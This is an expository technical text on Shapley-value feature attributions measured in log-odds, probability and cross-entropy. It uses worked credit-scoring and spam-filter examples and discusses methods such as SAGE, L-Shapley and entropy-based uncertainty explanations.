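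Whether this counts in favour of log-odds depends on the question. A lender who wants to know how much a feature adds to expected losses needs the base rate in the answer, but someone who wants to know what the filter learned about a word doesn't. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues prefer to show the base rate separately because people, including experts, tend to neglect it when they interpret a posterior probability.

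### Logistic regression

A logistic regression computes its log-odds as a weighted sum, $\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$. Suppose the features are independent, and we average the log-odds over the values that the removed features take in the population. Because the model is a sum, each removed feature is in effect set to its mean:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i x_i + \sum_{i\notin S}\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i].$$

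When feature $i$ joins, its mean gives way to its actual value and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average over orders is that same number:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

Suppose each missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default and the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments. An applicant who has missed three then gets an attribution of $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$ for that feature, which multiplies the odds of default by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The attribution depends on the comparison group as well as the model. If we instead compare the applicant with approved applicants, who have missed 0.1 payments on average, the coefficient is still 0.8 but the attribution is $0.8 \times 2.9 = 2.32$.

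We don't need to assume that the features are independent if we draw replacement values for the absent features without regard to the features that are present. We do need that assumption if we use conditional expectations, because a feature's contribution then depends on which other features are in the coalition. Even a feature with a coefficient of 0 can receive credit for the information it carries about another feature, as $x$ did in the $y^2$ example.

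### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent within each class, so its log-odds are already the prior plus a sum of weights of evidence. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derived its Shapley values in log-odds by the same route as for logistic regression:

$$\phi_i = w_i\left(\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid Y=0)} - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(X_i\mid Y=1)}{P(X_i\mid Y=0)}\right]\right).$$

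Here $w_i$ is a number from 0 to 1 that some versions of the classifier use to reduce a feature's influence. In the ordinary version it is 1. The calculation needs one pass over the possible values of each feature, instead of a pass over all the coalitions.

Suppose a word occurs in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of other messages, and half of all messages are spam. The word's presence has a weight of evidence of $\ln 10 = 2.303$, and its absence has a weight of $\ln(0.80/0.98) = -0.203$. The word occurs in 11 percent of all messages, so the average weight is 0.073. Subtracting this average from each weight gives a Shapley value of 2.230 for a message that contains the word and −0.276 for one that doesn't.

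Lemaire and colleagues give two reasons for explaining log-odds here. Log-odds rise and fall with the classifier's score, and they are a sum, which makes the formula possible. Only the second reason favours log-odds over probability, and it is one of convenience. Bayes' rule gives a better reason, because under it each term of the sum has a meaning.

The Shapley value and the weight of evidence differ only in their zero point. Weight of evidence is 0 for a value that is equally common in both classes, and the Shapley value is 0 for a value whose weight of evidence is average. The gap is the same for every input, so the distance between two inputs is identical in Shapley values and in log-odds contributions, as Lemaire and Clérot prove in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*. Grouping customers by the similarity of their explanations therefore gives the same groups with either measure. The sign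 of a single value can still differ, because a feature value with zero weight of evidence has a Shapley value of minus the average weight of evidence, which is rarely exactly 0.

The 2023 paper defines $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, but its formula averages each removed feature over the whole population, whatever the values of the known features. Features that are independent within each class are usually correlated overall, since a message with one typical spam word is more likely to be spam and therefore to contain another. The formula is exact when the removed features are replaced with values drawn independently of the known features. With true conditional expectations of the log-odds, a feature's contribution would again depend on the coalition.

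### When features overlap

Real features are rarely independent within each class, but a naive Bayes classifier assumes they are. Its attributions still add up because they describe the model, not the data. Suppose a credit file contains the same late-payment flag twice, under two names, and the flag is five times as common among defaulters as among other applicants. If 10 percent of applicants default, the flag should raise the probability of default to 35.7 percent. A naive Bayes model multiplies the odds by 5 twice and gives 73.5 percent. Each copy has a weight of 1.61, so the two add up to 3.22, double the evidence the flag provides.

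Sudjianto and Burakov define a measure that takes overlap into account in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. For each feature, they compare the log-odds of default given the whole record with the log-odds given everything except that feature:

$$W_i(x) = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid x) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid x_{-i}).$$

Suppose 10 percent of applicants with a certain credit history default, and learning how much of the card limit one of them uses raises that applicant's probability of default to 20 percent. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so this information adds $\ln 2.25 = 0.81$ units of conditional evidence. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko asked the same question in 2008 by removing a single feature, but they used a model's output probabilities instead of probabilities that describe the population.

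Conditional weights depend on what counts as one feature. Any two of a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use determine the third, so each would have a conditional weight of 0 if treated as a separate feature. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as a single block.

The sum of the conditional weights can be smaller or larger than the total evidence. The paper proves this with a duplicated feature and with a pair of features that are informative only together. As a numerical example of both, suppose half of all applicants default 20 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent, for an overall rate of 12.5 percent. In the first case, two identical flags mark the riskier half. In the second, each applicant has two unrelated yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time, and the riskier half are those whose two answers differ. In both cases, the total evidence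 for an applicant in the riskier half is the log-odds of 20 percent minus the log-odds of 12.5 percent, which is 0.56.

| | Duplicate flags | Informative only together |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one feature alone | 0.56 | 0 |
| Evidence from one feature, given the other | 0 | 0.56 |
| Sum of the two conditional weights | 0 | 1.12 |
| Evidence in both features | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.28 | 0.28 |

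Removing either duplicate changes nothing, because the other carries the same information. The sum counts the joint pair's information twice, because removing either member loses all of it.

By Good's additive property, if we reveal the features one at a time and measure each one's evidence given those already revealed, the pieces always sum to the evidence in the whole record. With the duplicate flags, the first one revealed gets 0.56 and the second gets 0. With the joint pair, these values are reversed. Because each feature's share depends on the order, we average over all the orders, which gives the Shapley value. Sudjianto and Burakov show that a model's own Shapley values match these averages if its probabilities are accurate and we average them, conditional on the known features, before taking log-odds.

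Averaging also hides the difference between the two cases. Their Shapley values in the bottom row of the table are identical, although one pair of features is redundant and the other is informative only when both features are known. The conditional weights distinguish the cases, as does the interaction between the features, which is −0.56 for the duplicates and +0.56 for the joint pair. These signs are reversed for applicants in the safer half, whose evidence is negative.

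The same approach works for a whole population. Credit analysts summarize a characteristic by its information value, which is its average weight of evidence among defaulters minus the average among non-defaulters. The duplicated flag has an information value of 0.53. Counting each copy separately gives a total of 1.07, and using conditional weights gives a total of 0. Averaging over orders gives each copy 0.27, so the two sum to their joint value of 0.53, up to rounding.

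Evidence can also change direction with context. In the credit data that Sudjianto and Burakov simulated, a short credit history raises an applicant's risk of default if they use less than about 18 percent of their card limit and lowers it if they use more. A traditional scorecard gives each length of history the same weight for every applicant, so it can't represent this reversal.

### Independent features that still don't add

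The effects of features may not add in log-odds, even when the features are unrelated. According to the documentation for Alibi, an open-source library for explaining models, omitting a variable that helps predict the outcome can change the log-odds ratios of the other variables in a logistic regression, even if the omitted variable is unrelated to them.

Suppose the log-odds start at 0, feature $A$ adds 2 when present, and an unrelated feature $B$ adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance. For someone who knows $B$, $A$ raises the log-odds by 2. Someone who doesn't know $B$ must average the probabilities for its two possible values. Without $A$ these are 0.047 and 0.953, which average 0.5. With $A$ they are 0.269 and 0.993, which average 0.631, or log-odds of 0.54. $A$ is therefore almost four times as strong as evidence for someone who knows $B$.

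This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which requires features to be independent within each class. $A$ and $B$ are independent in the whole population but not among the cases with $Y=1$, where a case that lacks $A$ is more likely to have the favourable value of $B$. So the exact results for logistic regression and naive Bayes require different kinds of independence. An analyst therefore shouldn't compare a feature's log-odds attributions between two models that use different sets of features, since the attribution may rise only because the second model predicts better.

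### Why boosted trees come with log-odds

A GitHub user, asstergi (2018), opened an issue in the SHAP repository titled *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*. They had trained a classifier with XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees, and the SHAP chart started and ended at values that could not be probabilities. They asked whether this was expected and how to interpret it. The reply explained that the algorithm computes SHAP values for the model's margin, which is its output before conversion to a probability, so the values are in log-odds.

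Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum so far, and in a binary classifier that sum is the log-odds. Because Shapley values are linear, software can explain each small tree exactly and add the results to get attributions in log-odds. This shortcut doesn't work for the probability, because the model applies the sigmoid to the total rather than to each tree. A random forest usually averages the probabilities of its trees, so the same shortcut gives Shapley values in probability. An analyst who explains both kinds of model with default settings may therefore be comparing values in different units.

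So log-odds are the default because they are easy to compute, not because they suit the questions users ask. SHAP's charts can label the axis with probabilities, but the bars keep their log-odds lengths, so equal distances along the axis represent unequal changes in probability.

Boosting does have a real connection to weight of evidence, which Sudjianto and Burakov describe in a footnote. If a fraction $\bar y$ of all cases default and a fraction $\bar y_\ell$ of those in one leaf of the first tree do, that leaf adds

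$$\frac{\bar y_\ell-\bar y}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

to the log-odds, before the usual damping. This approximates the weight of evidence of belonging to the leaf. With 10 percent defaults overall and 12 percent in the leaf, the leaf adds 0.22 and the true weight is 0.20. With 20 percent in the leaf, it adds 1.11 and the true weight is 0.81, so the approximation is good only for small differences. Later trees approximate the evidence that earlier ones left over, and training settings that prevent overfitting shrink all of these values. A leaf's output is therefore not a likelihood ratio, even though it has the same unit.

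### Extreme probabilities

Log-odds are unbounded, and when a probability is near 0 or 1, a tiny change in it changes the log-odds a lot. An error of 0.001 changes the log-odds by 0.004 when 0.501 is mistaken for 0.5, but by 0.69 when 0.999 is mistaken for 0.998. A Shapley value averages over many coalitions, and a few with extreme probabilities can contribute most of the result, as the rare 100-unit effect did in the SHAP example.

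How serious this is depends on what the attribution is for. If the aim is to understand how the model works, the log-odds for a single coalition have no estimation error, because they are what the model computed for that input. Estimation error does matter when the log-odds are treated as evidence about the world. For example, we can't determine from a test set of 10,000 cases whether log-odds of 9 (odds of about 8,100 to 1) or 12 (about 163,000 to 1) are right, yet the 3-unit difference is more than most features in an ordinary credit model contribute.

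An attribution is a difference between two log-odds, so an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels. Sudjianto and Burakov examined this in five simulated replicates of 300,000 credit records each, for which they could calculate the true conditional evidence. To estimate the risk without a given feature, they trained a second model on the remaining features, either to predict the actual defaults or to reproduce the full model's predicted probabilities. Training on the predicted probabilities gave more accurate estimates, provided the full model was accurate. A predicted probability is less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome, and the second model can reproduce errors in the full model that then cancel in the difference.

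Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are a separate problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Zintgraf and colleagues avoided this with the Laplace correction, which replaces $p$ with

$$\frac{pN+1}{N+K},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. With two classes and 1,000 examples, a probability of 1 becomes 0.999, and its log-odds become $\ln 1001 = 6.9$. With a million examples they become 13.8. The same certain prediction is therefore worth twice as much evidence in a model with more training data.

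With many classes, the correction also changes probabilities that didn't need correcting. For a million training images and 1,000 classes, it lowers a probability of 0.9999 to 0.9989, which reduces the log-odds from 9.2 to 6.8. It also limits the log-odds to an asymmetric range, from −13.8 to 6.9, so evidence against a class can reach much larger values than evidence for it.

A simpler remedy is to cap the probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov keep them between 0.0001 and 0.9999 when converting them to log-odds, which limits the log-odds to ±9.21. But the cap changes the output function and brings saturation back. If two features don't interact and each adds 6 to log-odds of 0, each has a Shapley value of 6. The cap makes them interact, because whichever comes second can add only 3.21, and each Shapley value falls to 4.6.

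Where possible, it is better to read the log-odds directly from the model than to convert them from probabilities. Boosted trees and neural networks compute the log-odds, or the class scores that determine them, before they compute any probability. Converting back loses information because, in the 32-bit arithmetic many networks use, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. Sudjianto and Burakov likewise apply their cap only to values they have to convert from probabilities. Methods that first average probabilities over many stand-in values still have to convert, since the average exists only as a probability.

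### Whether people can read the unit

Few people outside statistics have a feel for what 0.81 units of log-odds means. Alvarez-Melis and Kaur's team argue that the unit is nevertheless a natural one for human thought. They cite an 1885 experiment in which people's confidence was proportional to log-odds, a 1966 study in which people were less biased when they answered in log-odds than on a linear scale, and hypotheses about how the brain might encode log-odds. None of this shows that people can read log-odds on a chart, since the brain could use the scale internally without people being able to interpret a printed 0.81.

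Their own user study is closer to the question. They recruited 10 machine-learning practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience, chosen at random from 41 survey respondents. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 on average and with weight of evidence at 0.9. They worked through a tutorial designed to take about 40 minutes, then used a charting tool to answer questions about a random forest. The model sorted news articles into six categories by 59 features, such as length and tone. Participants thought aloud, and sessions averaged 1.7 hours.

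Participants generally understood weight of evidence. Their main difficulty was with prior probabilities, which the method separates out to help them. Seven of the 10 struggled with priors in the tutorial, spending a third of their time there on them, and most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still managed to answer main-task questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the tool also displayed the class probabilities. Some confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately.

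The study suggests that practitioners can learn to use log-odds charts with some training. It doesn't show that log-odds are easier to read than probabilities, because no group used a probability version of the tool, and none of the participants were laypeople. Dervovic and colleagues compared the two scales for coefficients and found that log-odds mainly made it harder to judge the size of a change. The two studies are compatible, because a reader can tell from log-odds which features count for and against a prediction, and which count most, without knowing how much any of them changes the probability.

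Good suggested a weight of evidence of 2 as a rule of thumb for evidence worth attention, and Alvarez-Melis and Kaur's team use it as a possible cutoff for what to display. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. Factors are often easier to explain than logarithms. In the spam filter, $A$ multiplies the odds of spam by 7.4 and $B$ by 20, and together they raise the odds from about 0.37 to 55. If features interact, each feature's factor is a geometric average over the orders in which the features can be added, and the factors still multiply to the total change in odds.

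## Cross-entropy: attributing the loss instead of the prediction

Attributions in probability or log-odds explain what a classifier predicted, whether or not it was correct. To find out which features made the prediction right or wrong, we can divide the cross-entropy loss among the features, since the loss depends on the label as well as the prediction. The attributions below are in log-probability, the negative of the loss, so a positive value means a feature brought the prediction closer to the label.

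The spam filter gives its message a 0.982 probability of being spam. If the message is spam, $A$ and $B$ receive attributions of 0.554 and 0.741 for the log-probability of the correct label. If it is instead a newsletter the user signed up for, the prediction is the same, and so are the attributions for the probability and log-odds of spam. But the correct label is now "not spam", and its log-probability falls from −0.313 with neither feature to −4.018 with both. $A$ receives −1.446 and $B$ −2.259, because both features raised the probability of the wrong label.

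The log-odds attributions can be calculated from these numbers. Since $\text{logit}(p) = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$ and Shapley values are linear, a feature's value in log-odds is its value when the label is "spam" minus its value when the label is "not spam". For $A$ this is 0.554 − (−1.446) = 2. A log-odds attribution therefore combines a feature's effects under both labels, while a loss attribution includes only its effect under the actual label.

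### The slope of log-probability against log-odds

Let $t$ be the log-odds of the label and $p$ its probability. The slope of $\ln p$ against $p$ is $1/p$, and the slope of $p$ against $t$ is $p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{d \ln p}{dt} = \frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p.$$

When $p$ is small, the slope is close to 1, so a change in log-probability is almost the same as the change in log-odds. When $p$ is near 1, the slope is close to 0. Log-probability therefore flattens only where the model is confident and right, while probability also flattens where $p$ is near 0.

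| Change in the label's probability | Probability | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.095 |

The two changes are equal in probability and in log-odds, but in log-probability the first is 24 times as large. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is only 0.105, so there is little left to reduce. (The curve also bends the same way everywhere, so two features that add up in log-odds and push in the same direction always have a negative interaction in log-probability.)

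The label can therefore change the order of the features as well as their signs. The three-feature model from the discussion of saturation gives the positive class log-odds of −1 with no features and 7 with all three. If the positive class is correct, $B$ reduces the loss more than $A$, with attributions of 0.45 and 0.26. If it is wrong, $A$ increases the loss more than $B$, with attributions of −1.90 and −1.22. Most of $A$'s effect comes when $C$ is present and the model already favours the positive class. At that point, there is almost no loss left for $A$ to remove if the class is correct, but each extra unit of log-odds adds nearly a full unit of loss if it is wrong.

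### True, predicted or random label

The true class is the natural label for explaining errors, but the predicted class can also be used. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), a paper on faster approximations for text and images, uses the log-probability of the predicted class in its experiments. This needs no correct label and gives the same result as the true class when the model is right. When the model is wrong, it explains why the model chose the class it did. For the newsletter, $A$ and $B$ receive 0.554 and 0.741, just as they would for real spam. In the paper's examples of a handwritten 3 that a network classified as an 8 and an 8 that it classified as a 3, the highest-ranked pixels were those that could form the predicted digit.

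Their paper also defines a version in which the label is random, with the probabilities that the model gives the full input:

$$v(S) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln p(y \mid x_S).$$

By linearity, the Shapley values are weighted averages of the values for each label. For $A$ in the spam filter, the weighted average is 0.982 × 0.554 − 0.018 × 1.446 = 0.518.

| Label | $A$ | $B$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
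| Spam | 0.554 | 0.741 | 1.295 |
| Not spam | −1.446 | −2.259 | −3.705 |
| Random, with the model's probabilities | 0.518 | 0.687 | 1.205 |

For a confident prediction like this one, a random label gives nearly the same result as the predicted class. The results differ more when the model is unsure. If the probability of spam rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the predicted class switches and its attributions change abruptly, while those for a random label barely change.

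One can also choose a label without using a loss, as Li and Zhang do when they attribute the log-odds of the true class. With two classes, the choice of label is fairly harmless for log-odds, because switching it only reverses the signs of the attributions, whereas for log-probability it also changes their sizes.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Loss attributions can reveal faults that prediction attributions miss. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They had four years of records, covering 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features, and trained the model on the first year, then ran it on the next three as if it were in use. Because the output is a duration, the loss was squared error, but the same method can divide a classifier's cross-entropy among its features.

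Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the average loss attribution of the "room 6" feature changed from negative to positive at the swap, meaning that the feature had begun to increase the error. Prediction attributions couldn't have shown this directly, because the model had not changed and treated procedures marked "room 6" as before.

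The team also found two problems they hadn't planted. A temporary fault in one hospital's record system had left the anesthesia field blank for some procedures, and this caused a spike in the loss attribution of the general anesthesia feature. A feature marking atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it. New catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure faster, so the model was relying on outdated durations.

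These attributions are harder to calculate than those for a tree model's raw output because, as with probability, the software can't explain each tree separately and add the results. Lundberg and colleagues instead compare the case with one background row at a time. They compute exact Shapley values for the raw output against that row, which requires only the tree paths that some mixture of the two inputs can follow. As an approximation, they then rescale these values to add up to the difference in loss between the row and the case. Finally, they average the results over the background rows, of which they used 200. The running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, leaves and background rows.

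Rescaling keeps the proportions of the raw-output attributions, so it can rank the features in the wrong order. In the three-feature model above, with the positive class as the label, it gives $A$ 0.36 and $B$ 0.27, but their exact values are 0.26 and 0.45. The approximation was good enough to reveal the swapped rooms, but small differences between features in a chart of rescaled values may come from the approximation.

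### SAGE: dividing the expected loss

A loss attribution for one case can also serve as a building block for judging a feature across a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) for this purpose. Its value function is the reduction in expected loss:

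$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's prediction averaged over the removed features, and $f_\emptyset$ is its average prediction over all inputs. By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its loss attributions for the individual cases. (SAGE averages the predictions before taking the loss, whereas the tree method computes the loss for each background row, and the two orders can give different results.)

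One could explain every case and average the results, but SAGE estimates the average directly:

1. Pick a random case with its label, and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the model's average prediction and compute its loss.
3. Reveal the features one at a time. After each one, average the model's predictions over stand-in values for the features that are still hidden, and compute the loss again.
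4. Credit each feature with the reduction in loss when it was revealed.
5. Repeat with new cases and orders, and average the credits.

This takes less computation because no single case needs an accurate explanation. In the paper's experiments, explaining each case separately took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE could find corrupted data, using a model trained on a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They added 1 to the month in one test set, and converted call length from minutes to seconds in a second and to hours in a third. The model's accuracy fell each time, and the change in SAGE values showed which feature had been altered.

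They also checked whether a feature set's total importance predicts how well a model performs with only those features. For each of five datasets, they retrained models on 1,500 to 5,000 random subsets of features and correlated the losses with the totals. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead was less than 0.002 on each. On the bank data, its correlation was 0.994, compared with 0.992 for a permutation test, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model gets. These margins give little reason to prefer SAGE to simpler methods; a better reason is that its values have a precise meaning when the model is good.

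*iSAGE* (2023) adapts the method to data streams, where new cases keep arriving. It again divides up the improvement in loss over the average prediction.

### Why an ideal model gives mutual information

Suppose a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, so it outputs the true $p(Y \mid x)$ for every input. If we remove features with conditional expectations, we average these probabilities over the possible values of the missing features, given the known ones. By the law of total probability, the result is $p(Y \mid x_S)$, the true probability given only the known features. The restricted model is therefore ideal too, and its expected cross-entropy is

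$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(Y \mid X_S)\big] = H(Y \mid X_S).$$

This quantity is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the features in $S$. With no features, the expected loss is $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about the label at the start. The reduction is

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

which is the definition of the mutual information between the features and the label. When feature $i$ joins $S$, it adds $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information it provides beyond what the known features already provide. Its SAGE value is the average of these amounts over all orders. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so an ideal model has no negative SAGE values.

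In the earlier example, a flag marks half of the applicants, who default 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the rest. A model that predicts the overall rate of 12.5 percent for everyone has an expected loss of 0.3768. With the flag, the expected loss is 0.5004 for flagged applicants and 0.1985 for the others, an average of 0.3495. The flag therefore provides 0.0273 nats of information. The expected loss for flagged applicants is higher than 0.3768 because a 20 percent risk leaves more uncertainty than a 12.5 percent one.

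Real classifiers aren't ideal, and their errors add to the loss. The extra loss from using probabilities $q$ when the true ones are $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. If the model's average prediction matches the base rate, then

$$v(S) = I(Y; X_S) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid X_S)\,\|\,f_S(X_S)\big)\big].$$

A feature's SAGE value is therefore the information it provides minus the inaccuracy it adds, each averaged over the orders in which features can be added. If the value is negative, the model uses the feature so badly that the added inaccuracy outweighs the information.

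This result depends on removing features with conditional expectations. In practice, SAGE usually draws the stand-in values from the whole dataset without regard to the known features. This can create impossible inputs, and the restricted model may no longer be ideal even if the full model is. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the connection with mutual information. In return, a feature that the model ignores always receives an attribution of 0.

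### Individual losses and confident errors

A feature that lowers the loss on average can still raise it for particular people, even if the model is ideal. The flag does this for 42.5 percent of applicants:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Contribution of the flag to log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, defaults | 10% | 0.470 |
| Flag, repays | 40% | −0.090 |
| No flag, defaults | 2.5% | −0.916 |
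| No flag, repays | 47.5% | 0.082 |
| Average | | 0.027 |

Most flagged applicants repay, and for each of them the flag makes the prediction worse. This isn't a fault in the model, because nobody could have known in advance which ones would repay. A negative loss attribution for one person is therefore only weak evidence of a fault, but a persistent run of them is much stronger, which is why the hospital charts showed attributions averaged over many procedures.

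Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single confident error can dominate a feature's average contribution. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by 0.01 in each of 999 cases, but in one other case it lowers the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.00001. That case adds 10.8 to the loss, more than the total reduction of 9.99 in the other cases, so the feature's average contribution is negative.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use the model. If an insurer uses its probabilities to set prices, a 1-in-100,000 event that happens may deserve that much weight. But the label may be wrong, in which case the attribution counts a correct prediction against the feature. Inspecting the cases with the largest losses can reveal such errors before anyone relies on an average.

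A bounded loss, such as the Brier score, also limits the damage. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and SAGE can use it because SAGE works with any loss. Covert and colleagues show that a restricted ideal model is still ideal under any strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only for the true probabilities. The Brier score is such a rule, so an ideal model's SAGE values still measure how much the features can improve prediction, but in reduced squared error instead of mutual information.

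### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Log-probability can also make Shapley values easier to approximate. Chen and colleagues based their method on the random-label value function above. With base-2 logarithms, $-v(S)$ is the average number of bits needed to record the model's output using a code designed for someone who knows only the features in $S$. The better those features predict the output, the fewer bits it takes.

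Their example is a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has little meaning alone, so its importance depends on the words around it. The exact Shapley value uses every combination of words, but distant words probably matter less than nearby ones.

Bayes' rule shows when we can ignore distant words. For a given label $y$, the contribution of word $i$ to coalition $S$ is

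$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x_S, x_i)}{p(y \mid x_S)} = \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid x_S, y)}{p(x_i \mid x_S)}.$$

Suppose that once we know the words near word $i$, distant words provide no further information about word $i$, whether or not we know the label. Adding distant words to $S$ then changes neither the numerator nor the denominator on the right, so the contribution of word $i$ stays the same. This is also true for log-odds, but not for probability.

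L-Shapley (L for "local") therefore calculates each word's Shapley value as if the only features were that word and those within $k$ places of it. For a text of $d$ words, this takes $2^{2k}d$ model evaluations, or $4d$ when $k$ is 1. For images, it uses nearby pixels instead of nearby words.

C-Shapley (for "connected") saves more by considering only unbroken runs of words. It evaluates "not heartwarming" but skips "It not heartwarming", a combination that rarely occurs in real text. A run $U$ of $u$ words contributes with weight

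$$\frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u}.$$

This is the chance that, in a random order, word $i$ comes after the other words in its run but before the two words bordering the run. The number of evaluations grows only with $k^2 d$.

Distant words are rarely completely irrelevant, so Chen and colleagues also bounded the error. If the remaining dependence, measured by a stricter version of mutual information, is at most $\varepsilon$, the average error of L-Shapley is at most $4\varepsilon$. Under a further condition on disconnected words, the error of C-Shapley is at most $6\varepsilon$.

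They compared L-Shapley and C-Shapley with three existing methods on film reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo! Answers, allowing each method $4d$ evaluations. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on the film reviews and C-Shapley on the Yahoo! questions, and both beat the existing methods on the news articles. The experiment tests the approximations but not the choice of output, because every method explained log-probability.

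### Explaining uncertainty when there is no label

A deployed model often has to work for days or years before anyone knows whether it was right. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the example of online advertising, where someone who sees an advert today may buy the product next week. They propose explaining how uncertain the model is, which requires no labels. One of their value functions is the negative entropy of the prediction:

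$$v(S) = -H(Y \mid x_S) = \sum_y p(y \mid x_S)\,\ln p(y \mid x_S).$$

This is again an average log-probability over random labels, but the labels now follow the prediction for each coalition instead of the prediction for the full input. In the spam filter, $A$ alone raises the probability of spam from 0.269 to 0.731. This swaps the probabilities of the two classes. Entropy doesn't depend on which class is more likely, so it stays at 0.582 and $A$ contributes nothing when it comes first. $A$'s Shapley value is 0.138 and $B$'s is 0.354, compared with 0.518 and 0.687 when the labels follow the full prediction.

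SHAP-KL instead uses the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full prediction and the coalition's prediction as its value function, $-D_{KL}(p(Y \mid x) \,\|\, p(Y \mid x_S))$. Watson and colleagues prove that this gives the same Shapley values as Chen and colleagues' random-label version. The two value functions differ by the entropy of the full prediction, which is the same for every coalition, so it cancels in each marginal contribution. In both versions, the Shapley values sum to the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction with no features, which is 1.205 for the spam filter.

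In their experiments, Watson and colleagues used a further variant, which averages the entropies of the predictions instead of taking the entropy of the average prediction. They applied it to a film review that was hard for a sentiment model to classify, and traced much of the uncertainty to a sentence that called the film entertaining but not great cinema. They also trained models on four small datasets, two of them medical, and added a little random noise to one feature of each test set. The altered features received large attributions, which suggests that the method can locate a change in the data before labels are available.

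*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) names Watson and colleagues' use of conditional entropy as a value function as the work closest to its own. It also lists expected loss and Kullback-Leibler divergence among the alternatives, and notes that each value function is used to answer a different question.

Entropy cannot fully replace the loss, because a model can be confident and wrong. After rooms 6 and 13 were swapped in the hospital data, a model's confidence could have stayed the same, since both room numbers appeared in the training data. An entropy attribution would then have shown nothing unusual. An analyst can use entropy for early warnings, but needs the labels to find errors that don't change the model's confidence.

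## Averaging before or after the transformation

A single baseline gives each coalition one input and one output, so there is nothing to average. A background dataset gives each coalition one probability per row, which we have to reduce to a single number. We can average the probabilities and then apply the output function, or apply it to each probability and then average. The two orders give the same result when the output function is linear, but log-odds and cross-entropy are nonlinear, so the results generally differ.

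The order of averaging and transformation can matter as much as the unit. In the example from SHAP's documentation with the 100-unit effect, averaging the log-odds of the background rows makes $B$ about 12 times as important as $A$. If we instead average the probabilities before taking log-odds, the attributions are still in log-odds, but $A$ receives −0.466 and $B$ −0.109, which makes $A$ about 4 times as important as $B$.

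### Five value functions

Let $P_S$ be the probability of the class when the features in $S$ keep their values and a random stand-in supplies the rest. It varies from one stand-in to the next, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. The three outputs then give five value functions:

- Average probability: $\mathbb{E}[P_S]$
- Log-odds of the average probability: $\text{logit}(\mathbb{E}[P_S])$
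- Average log-odds: $\mathbb{E}[\text{logit}(P_S)]$
- Loss of the average prediction: $-\ln \mathbb{E}[P_S]$
- Average loss: $\mathbb{E}[-\ln P_S]$

In the two losses, $P_S$ is the probability of the label. As before, we reverse their signs to get attributions in log-probability.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives an example in which a coalition's log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, depending on the stand-in. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982.

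| Value function | Value for this coalition |
|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.741 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | 1.05 |
| Average log-odds | 2 |
| Loss of the average prediction | 0.300 |
| Average loss | 0.356 |

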